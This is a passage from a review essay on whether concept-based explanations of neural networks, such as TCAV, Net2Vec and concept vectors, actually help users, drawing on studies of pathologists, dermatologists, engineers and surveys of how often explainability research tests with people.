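Furby and colleagues classified 45 of the 93 adjustments as attempts to explore how the model responds rather than to correct it, for instance by moving a slider to an intermediate value. Exploration can make the model's current answer worse while teaching the user about the model. In both studies, people generally used the sliders less as they went on, which could mean that they had learned how the model behaves or that they had lost interest. But for concepts the blackjack models had predicted wrongly, players kept making about two adjustments each time, which is hard to explain by loss of interest alone.

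Other experiments in which people edited a model were more successful. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) changed the kind of pictures a model had to classify, so that some concepts it had learned to use became misleading. Participants then chose which concepts to remove. This improved the model more than removing concepts at random, and almost as much as retraining it. Another team later repeated the study. In an experiment by Mysore and colleagues (2023), people edited the concepts in their own profiles in a document recommendation system, and the recommendations became 20 to 47 per cent more accurate.

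These results suggest that named concepts can be useful for adjusting a model even when they are mediocre explanations of it. The comparison with random removal shows that people's choices contributed something. Neither system provides much evidence that TCAV or Net2Vec helps users, because those methods give users nothing to adjust.

### Weighing the results

The best evidence on whether concept explanations help users comes from studies that include a baseline without explanations, and their results are mixed. CRAFT helped people predict a model's outputs in two of three tasks. Concept explanations did not help people find a bias in the experiment by Sixt and colleagues, and the benefit in blackjack is uncertain. The study of twelve doctors came closest to real use, but it had no such baseline and so cannot show a benefit, which leaves the evidence weakest for professionals.

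When groups are small, a nonsignificant result is also weak evidence that an explanation is useless. Judging by the margins of error that Furby and colleagues report, the difference between two groups of 13 blackjack players has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. An experiment of that size would miss a real five-point improvement more often than detect it.

Users' ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for measuring their performance. At the end of the blackjack study, participants rated how well the explanations helped them to understand the model. Those who had used the more accurate model without any explanations gave an average score of 0.74 out of 1, while those who had also seen its concepts gave 0.78, the highest average of any group. Since people can give high ratings without having seen an explanation, the favourable ratings for FaCT's concepts are weak evidence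 that anyone understood the network.

None of these four teams showed participants a TCAV score or a Net2Vec mask. The participants who tested ACE saw groups of segments, but not the TCAV scores that ACE calculates for them. Ramaswamy and colleagues included TCAV in their computational tests, but showed people weighted lists of concepts from a different method. Furby and colleagues tested bottleneck models, and Colin and colleagues tested heat maps.

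Their findings apply only partly to TCAV and Net2Vec. The tests of ACE suggest that people can recognise a concept from a handful of pictures, which TCAV and Net2Vec also require. But people also have to understand that a TCAV score measures how consistently a concept influences the network, not how strongly. An experiment could show people a chart of scores for a network whose behaviour the researchers know and ask which concept they would have to remove to change the network's answers. If most people picked the concept with the highest score when a lower-scoring one mattered more, the chart would have misled them even though its scores were correct.

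## Use by specialists and engineers

Specialists have used concept vectors most directly in pathology, where doctors who diagnose disease from tissue under the microscope steered an image search with them. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built the search tool, SMILY, and tested it with pathologists. Several of the researchers, including Been Kim, had also worked on TCAV.

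### Sliders for a pathology search

A pathologist who is unsure about a biopsy often looks for similar tissue from earlier patients with a known diagnosis. The search tool SMILY uses a ready-made neural network to turn the new image into a list of 128 numbers, then shows the stored images with the closest numbers. But these images may not be similar in the way that matters for the diagnosis. In prostate cancer, how much the glands have fused helps to separate grade 3 from grade 4, but the network may match images by their amount of connective tissue.

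SMILY has a slider for each of several medical concepts. Two pathologists labelled 100 images for these concepts, and a linear classifier produced a CAV for each one. When a user moves the "fused glands" slider, the tool adds a multiple of that concept's CAV to the numbers that represent the query image and searches again from the new point.

For example, suppose the network produced only two numbers per image, the query were at (2, 1) and the CAV for fused glands were (0.6, 0.8). A stored image at (2, 0.8) has no fused glands and is 0.2 away from the query. Another at (2.5, 1.7) has fused glands and is 0.86 away, so it ranks lower. Setting the slider to +0.5 moves the query to (2.3, 1.4). The distances are now 0.67 and 0.36, so the image with fused glands ranks first.

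The CAVs needed few labels: those trained on 20 images had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those trained on all the labelled images for the concept. Searching for less of a concept was harder than searching for more. Users who asked for less "fused glands" expected separate glands, but the search sometimes returned tissue with no glands. The team fixed this with relative CAVs, which use the opposite concept as the comparison.

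Cai and colleagues tested the sliders on 40 searches covering four concepts. Two pathologists rated how strongly the results showed the concept, without knowing which searches had used the slider. The average rating was 5.4 out of 7 with the slider and 2.6 without it, and the concept was stronger with the slider in 99 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the vectors matched their labels, at least for those four concepts.

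However, they were not perfectly specific. Another pathologist, working from the search results alone, named most of the concepts correctly, but for fused glands also named three other concepts. The fused-glands slider, at its maximum, sometimes brought up harmless connective tissue with small dots that look like heavily fused glands.

### What the pathologists gained

Twelve pathologists then used SMILY on prostate images that had received conflicting diagnoses. Each diagnosed three images with SMILY and three with a conventional search, which only listed the most similar images in order. The table shows their average ratings on seven-point scales.

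| | SMILY | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Capability of the system | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Willingness to use it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and all twelve pathologists preferred SMILY. They also had to look through fewer pages of results. But neither the accuracy of their diagnoses nor their confidence in them improved significantly.

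The study was too small to rule out a substantial effect on accuracy. It produced only 36 diagnoses for each kind of search. If about 70 per cent of them were right and all were independent, the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of search would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Cai and colleagues say that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

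It is also unclear how much the sliders contributed, because SMILY had two other main tools for refining a search. Users could crop the image to the part that mattered, or pick good examples from the results and ask for more like them. The conventional search had none of these tools, so the comparison measures their combined effect.

Some signs suggest that the sliders themselves were useful. The median time for one adjustment was 15 seconds with a slider, compared with 86 seconds when choosing examples. One pathologist kept choosing examples that shared an irrelevant feature with the original image, and corrected this only by moving a slider. Testing a version of SMILY without the sliders would have shown whether such cases amount to a measurable benefit.

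The same control can lead to confirmation bias, a danger Cai and colleagues acknowledge. A doctor who suspects grade 4 can move the slider towards fused glands, see more images of grade 4 and feel confirmed. One participant worried about putting too much of their own interpretation into the search.

SMILY does not explain predictions or show the pathologist why the network rates two images as similar, but some participants used the tools to investigate this themselves. When the results surprised them, they formed a theory about which feature the network had responded to, removed that feature and searched again. This may have helped them distinguish the network's mistakes from their own, but the study did not check whether their theories were correct.

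### Dermatologists shown a model's reasons

Skin cancer researchers have run larger studies of explanations in medical terms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues chose not to use CAVs. They argue that existing CAV methods for skin cancer describe what a network has learned across a whole dataset, which is useful for checking its quality, but a doctor needs reasons for the diagnosis of one lesion.

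They instead trained a network to recognise features that dermatologists use. Fourteen dermatologists marked these features on 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles. The network predicts which features are present, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion. The system diagnoses melanoma if the network finds at least two signs of melanoma. The explanation lists the features and outlines them on the image. This is close to a concept bottleneck model, because the diagnosis depends on the listed features.

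In the study's three phases, clinicians diagnosed images first without the system, then with its diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the last two phases with 76 dermatologists while recording their eye movements. The table shows the participants' balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight.

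| Help available | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | – |
| The system's diagnosis | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| The diagnosis and an explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |

In the 2024 study, most of the improvement came from the diagnosis itself. Adding the explanation raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.34). In the 2025 study, it raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.013). These results are compatible because the plausible ranges for the effect overlap. Judging by the p-values, the range is from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 3 in the 2024 study, and from a gain of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 5 in the 2025 study.

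### Trust without better judgement

The explanations had a clearer effect on clinicians' attitudes. In the 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues report that the explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by an average of 12 per cent and their trust in the system's diagnoses by almost 18 per cent.

These percentages make the changes sound bigger than they were. In the same paper, average trust rose from about 6.7 to 7.0 on a ten-point scale and average confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8, both increases of less than 4 per cent. The higher percentages are probably averages of the percentage changes for individual images. Such averages exaggerate improvement, because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100 per cent while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only −50 per cent.

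A doctor's greater trust in the system helps patients only when the system is right. With explanations, clinicians' agreement with the system rose slightly, from 77.1 to 79.5 per cent of cases. When the system was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0 to 67.9 per cent. This second increase was not statistically significant and may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the explanations helped clinicians spot mistakes.

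Clinicians also trusted the system equally whether it reported low or high certainty. Their trust depended more on whether they agreed with it, averaging 7.6 when they did and 4.8 when they did not. For melanomas, they also trusted it somewhat more when it listed the same features they had marked earlier, although a clinician and the system can agree on the features and both be wrong.

Experience may also affect how much explanations help. Clinicians with more experience in dermoscopy, the examination of skin with a special magnifier, tended to gain slightly more from them. The group that rarely used dermoscopy was the most accurate with the system's diagnosis alone, but its accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. Beginners may not be able to judge whether a listed feature is present. The 2025 study found no link between experience and benefit, although it measured experience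 in years rather than by how people used dermoscopy.

### How far to believe the gain in accuracy

The 2025 study provides the best evidence so far that explanations in familiar terms make specialists more accurate, but the improvement was small. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so a gain of 2.8 percentage points is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per person on average. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

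The order of the phases is a bigger problem. Every dermatologist saw the images first without explanations and then, at least two weeks later, with them. Chanda and colleagues did not tell participants that the images were the same, and cite research in which radiologists were poor at recognising images they had seen before. But people can improve with practice even without recognising the images, or take more care the second time. A control group that saw the plain diagnosis twice would have shown how much accuracy improves without explanations.

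Explanations also give dermatologists more to look at, and the extra attention might improve a diagnosis regardless of the explanation's content. In the eye-tracking data, when dermatologists agreed with the system, their gaze settled on an average of 14.2 points per case without explanations and 16.7 with them. The increase was similar when they disagreed. Colin and colleagues controlled for the effect of extra attention in their experiments with lay participants by showing one group maps unrelated to the model, but the skin cancer studies had no such group.

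The 2025 study showed the clearer benefit, but its explanations were less closely tied to the system's decision. In the first system, the listed features determined the diagnosis. To improve accuracy, the 2025 team trained the network to predict the diagnosis directly, alongside the features, so the features no longer determine it. They may still be correct and help a dermatologist by pointing out something easy to miss, but they are weaker evidence of how the system reached its answer.

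The team suggest more practical reasons for the better result. The newer system was more accurate, it showed only its highest-confidence explanation, and participants did not have to rate their trust and confidence after every image. All three reasons are plausible, but the study cannot separate their effects. Its conditions also differed from those in a clinic, where most lesions are clearly harmless and doctors know something about the patient.

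### Other clinicians

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found six studies of concept-based explanations and calls their results promising. In the largest prospective study, 46 participants at six hospitals judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75 per cent of cases. In another, five gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations to gradient-based heat maps. Both results are participants' opinions, and in the skin cancer studies opinions improved more reliably than accuracy did.

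Ten radiologists who read prostate scans with heat maps reported low trust and no clinical benefit, and a companion study found that such maps did not help radiologists detect lesions. In a separate study, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately when they used interactive concept-based explanations. The review concludes that the type of explanation matters for clinical use. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the groups were tiny, the studies differed in design, and the interactivity may itself have helped.

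Explanations can also make specialists perform worse. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) studied sonographers who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Their model explained its estimates by comparing parts of the image with typical examples, called prototypes, rather than by using CAVs. Nicolson found that explanations can reduce both trust and performance when they do not match how users make the decision themselves. Opinions were sharply divided on whether the explanations helped.

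This fits the finding from the skin cancer research that trust rises when a system's explanations match the reasons a doctor would give. It also creates a dilemma for designers when a network relies on something doctors do not use, because an accurate explanation may put doctors off, while a more familiar one may mislead them about how the network works.

Nicolson's thesis concludes from such cases that researchers should measure how useful a method is for a specified purpose and kind of user, such as an engineer looking for faults or a clinician making a diagnosis, because it may be impossible to measure how well the method explains a model in general. By this standard, an explanation can be useful to one group but not another, so a study of dermatologists provides little evidence about whether TCAV helps engineers.

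### Looking for faults

Nicolson developed TextCAVs, a method for engineers that needs no labelled example pictures. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and learns a linear formula that converts CLIP's features into those of the network being examined. An engineer can then type a phrase, and the method turns it into a concept vector for measuring the network's sensitivity to that concept, as in TCAV.

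This makes it quick to try many concepts, which matters when nobody knows what the fault is. Nicolson used the method to debug a network that classifies chest X-rays. Many chest X-rays show support devices such as tubes, and a network could learn to treat the device as a sign of disease. However, the vector now also depends on what CLIP associates with the phrase and on how well the formula converts it.

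Nicolson also tested TextCAVs on networks with a trojan, a hidden rule that somebody has deliberately trained into them, such as giving a particular answer whenever a certain object appears in the picture. TextCAVs listed five concepts for each affected class, and the measure of success was the share of online workers who could identify the trigger. This is a much better test of usefulness than asking whether a list looks convincing, since the right answer is known. But the result would show that TextCAVs helps users only if the workers also did better than people given another method or no help.

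CAVs have also helped researchers study how a system learns. Schnoor and colleagues mention that CAVs have been used to analyse how AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, acquired chess concepts during training. Researchers can find out when a concept becomes readable from the network's activations, but this does not establish that the program uses the concept to choose its moves.

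Showing that such concepts can improve a person's chess would require a different kind of experiment, in which players study positions chosen to illustrate a concept and then solve new ones. A second group would need to practise on equally difficult positions not chosen for the concept, because studying any chess positions may improve a player's results. Only the difference between the groups would be evidence that the concept had taught the first group something.

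### Repairing a network

Engineers who know that a network relies on something it should ignore can use a CAV to correct the network. This step was missing when a doctor told TCAV's inventors that she would like their eye-disease model to put less emphasis on one sign. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares several correction methods, two of which use CAVs.

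The faults they had in mind were misleading shortcuts. One network recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and another detected pneumonia from marks that differed between hospitals. Such a network can score well in ordinary tests because the test pictures often contain the same shortcut, but then fail on pictures without it, such as those from a new hospital.

The simpler of the two CAV methods, P-ClArC, suppresses the shortcut in the activations. If $a$ is the list of activations and $v$ is a CAV of length 1 for the copyright tag, the basic operation is

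$$a'=a-(a\cdot v)\,v$$

If the activations are (4, 3) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 4.8. Subtracting 4.8 times the CAV from the activations leaves (1.12, −0.84), which is at right angles to the CAV. The later layers then get no information from the CAV's direction about whether the tag was present.

The other method, RR-ClArC, trains the network further with a penalty for conceptual sensitivity to the shortcut. It takes more computation than P-ClArC but changes the network itself.

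Both methods need an accurate direction. Suppose a tag raises only the first of two activations, so its effect is (1, 0), but a classifier separates the pictures best along (1, −1). Removing that direction turns the tag's effect into (0.5, 0.5), so half of it remains in the first activation and the second now responds to the tag too. A pattern-based CAV, which points along the tag's effect, would remove it completely in this example. If the CAV also partly represents the horse, the correction removes useful evidence too.

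Delzer and Bender deliberately made the comparison difficult by using few training pictures and a very strong link between the shortcut and the correct answer, which they also kept in the pictures used to choose each method's settings. They included both artificial and real images. Besides the CAV methods, they tested one other explanation-based method and two established methods that don't use explanation techniques.

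The methods based on explanation techniques generally did better than the other two. The most consistent method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, does not use CAVs. It generates altered versions of the training pictures and adds them to the training set to break the link between the shortcut and the answer. The study therefore supports using explanation techniques for repair, but not CAVs as the first choice.

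The CAV methods also need labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut, and labelling by hand is often impractical. Delzer and Bender tried an automatic tool that groups pictures with similar heat maps, but it worked poorly when features were complex or when few pictures broke the pattern. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the only method in the comparison that did not need these labels.

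Rare exceptions also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose an engineer has 200 pictures for checking the corrected network, and only four show a horse without a tag or a tag without a horse. Classifying one more of those four correctly raises the accuracy on them by 25 percentage points, so choosing between two settings may be little better than guessing. Delzer and Bender consider this a serious obstacle in safety-critical fields, where data are often scarce.

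When a repair works, its benefit is easier to measure than that of an explanation. The engineer can compare the accuracy of the original and corrected networks on pictures without the shortcut, and nobody has to understand a score or change their mind. Similarly, in SMILY's slider test, pathologists only judged whether the search returned more of the right tissue. Engineers and doctors can therefore benefit from a concept vector without receiving an explanation. But somebody still has to notice the copyright tag before an engineer can use the vector to remove it, and an explanation could help them notice it.

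## How often explanations are tested on people, and whether they must be

Most papers on explainable AI report no experiment with people, so the studies of pathologists, dermatologists and blackjack players are exceptions. Survey estimates of the share of papers that do report one range from less than 1 per cent to almost half, because the surveys covered different fields and counted different things as a test.

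### Counting the studies

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with phrases such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. They kept the 253 that also had "human" or "user" closely followed by a word such as "evaluation", "test" or "interview". Three people scored each of these papers. Sixteen were off topic, 109 had no study with people, and 128 included a study with people, which is 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

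That figure is best read as a minimum, because it assumes that none of the other 18,001 papers tested people, and nobody checked them. The search terms did not include "study" or "participants", so the search could miss an abstract that mentions "a user study with 100 participants". A paper may also describe its experiment only in the main text, which the search did not cover. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the rate only to 7 per cent. Reading a random 200 of the excluded papers would have been a better check. If a tenth of those had contained a study, the margin of error would have been about four percentage points.

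Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, found user studies in 11 per cent of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. By its count, 77 per cent proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness. Concept-based explanations were the most common topic, at 31 per cent.

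The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them. The check covered all 20 questions, so little can be inferred from it about the model's accuracy on the user-study question. If the model had wrongly reported a user study in 12 per cent of the papers without one, those mistakes alone could account for the 11 per cent. The error rate on this question is probably lower, since a user study is easy to recognise. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Still, 11 per cent is the most relevant figure for methods like TCAV, because TCAV first appeared at one of the three conferences surveyed.

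Explanations are tested on people more often in medicine. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies that applied explanation techniques to radiological images, such as CT scans and mammograms. They found no validation of the explanation in 178 of them (48 per cent). Another 104 validated it with experts or users, and 74 combined several kinds of validation, usually including expert feedback. So between about 28 and 48 per cent of the studies consulted people.

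However, Fotopoulos and colleagues point out that the experts typically judged only whether an explanation looked plausible. A plausible explanation may still not match what the model computes. Ten studies instead used quantitative metrics, which mostly measured the quality of the predictions rather than the explanations. The review excluded microscope slides and close-up photographs of skin, so it does not cover the pathology search tool SMILY or the melanoma studies.

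### What the studies leave out

For their position paper *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) examined 607 papers that contain user studies. That many papers is further evidence that 0.7 per cent is too low. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers that Suh and colleagues found, the rate would be at least 3.3 per cent.

Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the studies are hard to reproduce and do not discuss their limitations. Most also lack a baseline or a placebo explanation, and their participants and tasks differ from those in real use. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the model, such as the unrelated maps Colin and colleagues showed one group. Suppose people predict a model's answers with 60 per cent accuracy unaided, 66 per cent with a placebo and 68 per cent with the real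 explanation. Without the placebo group, the researchers would attribute the whole eight-point gain to the explanation's content, which added only two points.

Suh and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the 128 papers they counted. Thirteen did not report the number of participants, and several tested only two or three experts. Many studies only asked people whether a method was explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was obviously bad. Such studies count towards the total but provide almost no evidence that explanations help people. The TCAV paper could count too, although none of its 50 participants saw a TCAV score.

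Weak reporting also makes it hard to combine results. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, notes that many studies omit the participants' age, gender or familiarity with AI. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a review of 97 papers, Rong and colleagues found that user evaluations drew little on the cognitive or social sciences, which have long experience with such experiments. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), they also found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance, and attributed the inconsistency mainly to differences in method.

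### Why usefulness has to be measured

The argument for requiring user studies starts from the premise that an explanation is for someone. Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, which the sender cannot assume anybody has received and understood. The premise is also part of Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms, so calling a method interpretable in their sense is a claim about people.

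The next premise is that a technical score cannot show how useful an explanation is to its user. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of an explanation that identifies what would have changed a model's decision, which can be perfectly faithful and still useless if it identifies only the person's age, which they cannot change. In another example, a heat map correctly marks a lesion in a mammogram, but the radiologist has already found the lesion and needs help deciding what to do about it.

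*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes two experiments that support this premise. In the first, professional fraud analysts judged past online purchases for which the researchers knew the right answers. For some purchases the analysts saw only the model's score, and for others they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter, three popular methods that estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. None of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions.

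The second experiment was a simplified version of matching papers to reviewers. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted parts of the text. Most of them believed the highlights helped, but as a group they made significantly worse decisions than participants who saw only the model's score. In one example, SHAP did not clearly highlight the passage about rising river levels that distinguished the right document from the others.

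These experiments show that popular explanations can fail at tasks they seem suited to. But they cover only two tasks and no concept-based method, so they do not justify Chen and Talwalkar's broader conclusion that existing methods are not useful for decision-making. The dermatologists in the 2025 melanoma study did improve slightly. Still, if explanations help in some tasks and harm in others, a researcher cannot assume a benefit without measuring it.

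Practitioners' reports that explanations helped them are not a good substitute for user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and about three-quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately. Only four had run a user study, and 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. People who found explanations useful may also have been more willing to answer the survey. Such reports need checking because participants in the matching experiment also felt helped.

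### Faithfulness before users

One reply is that researchers must first test faithfulness by computation, because people may prefer a simple explanation to a true one. Been Kim (2021), TCAV's first author, writes in the slides for her lecture *Interpretability* that there is "no point testing with humans" if a method fails when the right answer is known. In one of her examples, researchers paste the same object into pictures of forests, bedrooms and kitchens. The object cannot help a network tell these scenes apart, so an explanation that treats it as important is wrong.

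Kim also describes how she and her colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers. The network then made useless predictions, but most of the saliency methods they tested produced maps similar to those for the trained network. Asking people how much they liked the maps would not have revealed this. The slides include other researchers' warning that an evocative graphic can make viewers feel they understand something, whether or not the graphic is accurate.

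This is a good argument about the order of the tests, but it does not make the later ones unnecessary. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that an explanation usually has to be faithful, but add that faithfulness is not enough. They want user studies to measure how well people perform a task, rather than whether people find an explanation plausible or faithful. The risk that people will like a false explanation is therefore mainly an objection to opinion surveys.

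Experiments with people can reveal dangers that tests of the model alone cannot. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* summarises a study of more than 1,500 participants by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's decisions, including the wrong ones.

Requiring faithfulness first is also difficult because researchers have no agreed test for it. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a saliency method can pass one test and fail another, and the deletion tests and surrogate models for concept explanations can conflict in the same way. A tool can also help users without being faithful to a model. Chen and Talwalkar report that people in the matching experiment did best with a tool that highlighted similar passages in the two documents but did not explain the model.

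### Research on what a network has learned

Another reply is that some research on explanations is basic science. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept this. They mainly criticize methods that claim to be useful to stakeholders, and they exempt work on a model's internals done mainly for scientific understanding. Suh and colleagues also exempt scientific discoveries that experts can check directly, though they believe such cases are a small minority.

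The exemption applies to Net2Vec's main findings about filters, but not to the claim that TCAV suits people with little machine-learning expertise. Even a scientific paper can make claims about people in passing, for instance by calling its concepts "human-understandable". Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise papers that use this phrase without defining a concept. Researchers who use the phrase should at least test whether people recognise the concepts.

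Some researchers would also develop new methods first and work out definitions and standards later, as happened in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning's progress was clear from measurable gains in predictive accuracy, but research on explanations has no comparable measure. This is a strong answer, and well-designed user studies could help provide such a measure.

In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account of the same paper, Srinivas (2026) recalls that a 2023 workshop he helped organise on practical applications received surprisingly few papers about them. He says he is "not sure" whether explanation tools let anyone do something that would otherwise be hard.

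### The cost of a good study

Experiments with people take a lot of resources. In her talk *Directions in Interpretability*, Ruth Fong (2023), Net2Vec's first author, says researchers need web development skills, money to pay participants, and time for ethical approval and quality control. Chen and Talwalkar add that their fraud analysts had to take time from their normal work.

A study can also need many participants, perhaps more than the number of doctors in a specialist clinic. With separate groups, it needs about 1,250 independent judgements per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent. If each person judges 16 images, each group needs nearly 80 people, and more in practice because one person's answers are not independent of each other.

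A cheap study that misleads can be worse than none. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) warns that people may seem to understand a network only because they and the network are both usually right. If a network and a participant each name the correct animal in 95 per cent of pictures, they must agree on at least 90 per cent of them, even when the participant has learned nothing about the network. A better test includes many pictures that the network gets wrong, as two of Colin and colleagues' tasks did.

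Chen and Talwalkar propose simulated users as an inexpensive first step. The researcher trains a second model on what a person would see, such as a transaction, the fraud model's score and an explanation, and checks how well it predicts the right answer. If the second model does no better with the explanation than without it, the explanation probably adds little usable information. In the fraud task, this method gave the same negative result as the test with real analysts.

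However, the simulation can miss benefits that come from how information is presented. Showing the total of a blackjack hand may help a beginner, but it doesn't help a program that already sees every card. Chen and Talwalkar do not claim that simulated users imitate human decisions, and recommend using them only to choose which explanations to test on people.

Suh and colleagues compare releasing an untested explanation method to selling a drug without clinical trials. The comparison is fair for a system that a hospital is about to use, but less so for a paper that introduces a method. Drug researchers publish results from laboratory studies and small trials long before a large trial, and many promising drugs then fail. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* recommends a similar series of studies for explanations. Computational tests would then be enough to publish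 a method, but not to claim that it helps doctors.

### Kim and Fong's later views

The inventors of TCAV and Net2Vec share much of this concern. Kim co-wrote the three-level scheme for evaluating explanations. In her 2021 slides, she tells researchers to evaluate a method with its final task in mind and warns that "'users like the explanation' says nothing". She adds that helping people distrust a model is often more important than helping them trust it.

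Kim's slides also describe a test of this kind. Participants imagined working for a company that sold an animal classifier, and decided whether to recommend the model after seeing its predictions and saliency maps. When the model relied on a misleading shortcut, they hesitated to recommend it, mostly because the explanations looked wrong. Kim's answer to whether such maps can reveal a shortcut was "maybe!". A 2022 paper she co-wrote has a more pessimistic title, *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*.

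The same slides introduce TCAV as a measure of "how much a concept" mattered to a prediction, but its score measures how consistently the concept raises the logit. If the method's inventor simplifies the score this way in a lecture, other users will probably read it as a measure of strength too.

Fong's change of emphasis is clearer, since the Net2Vec paper did not include a study with people. In her 2023 talk, she called for moving from automated to human-centred evaluation and for involving people in designing and deploying explanations. She wants the field to reward studies with people as it rewards new datasets. By the time of the talk, she had helped run several such studies, including HIVE and the experiment on how many concepts people can handle.

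In another of these projects, Fong and her colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings, and showed them several types of explanation, including a list of concepts with numerical weights. Users liked that this list resembled the way people identify birds, but some found the concepts too generic and the numbers unclear or overwhelming. People who knew a lot about AI wanted more concepts and more numbers, while one with little background in AI said it "would go right over my head". Interviews cannot measure whether an explanation improves anyone's decisions, and these users did not see TCAV scores. But their reactions give reason to doubt that familiar words alone make an explanation accessible to the non-experts TCAV was designed for.
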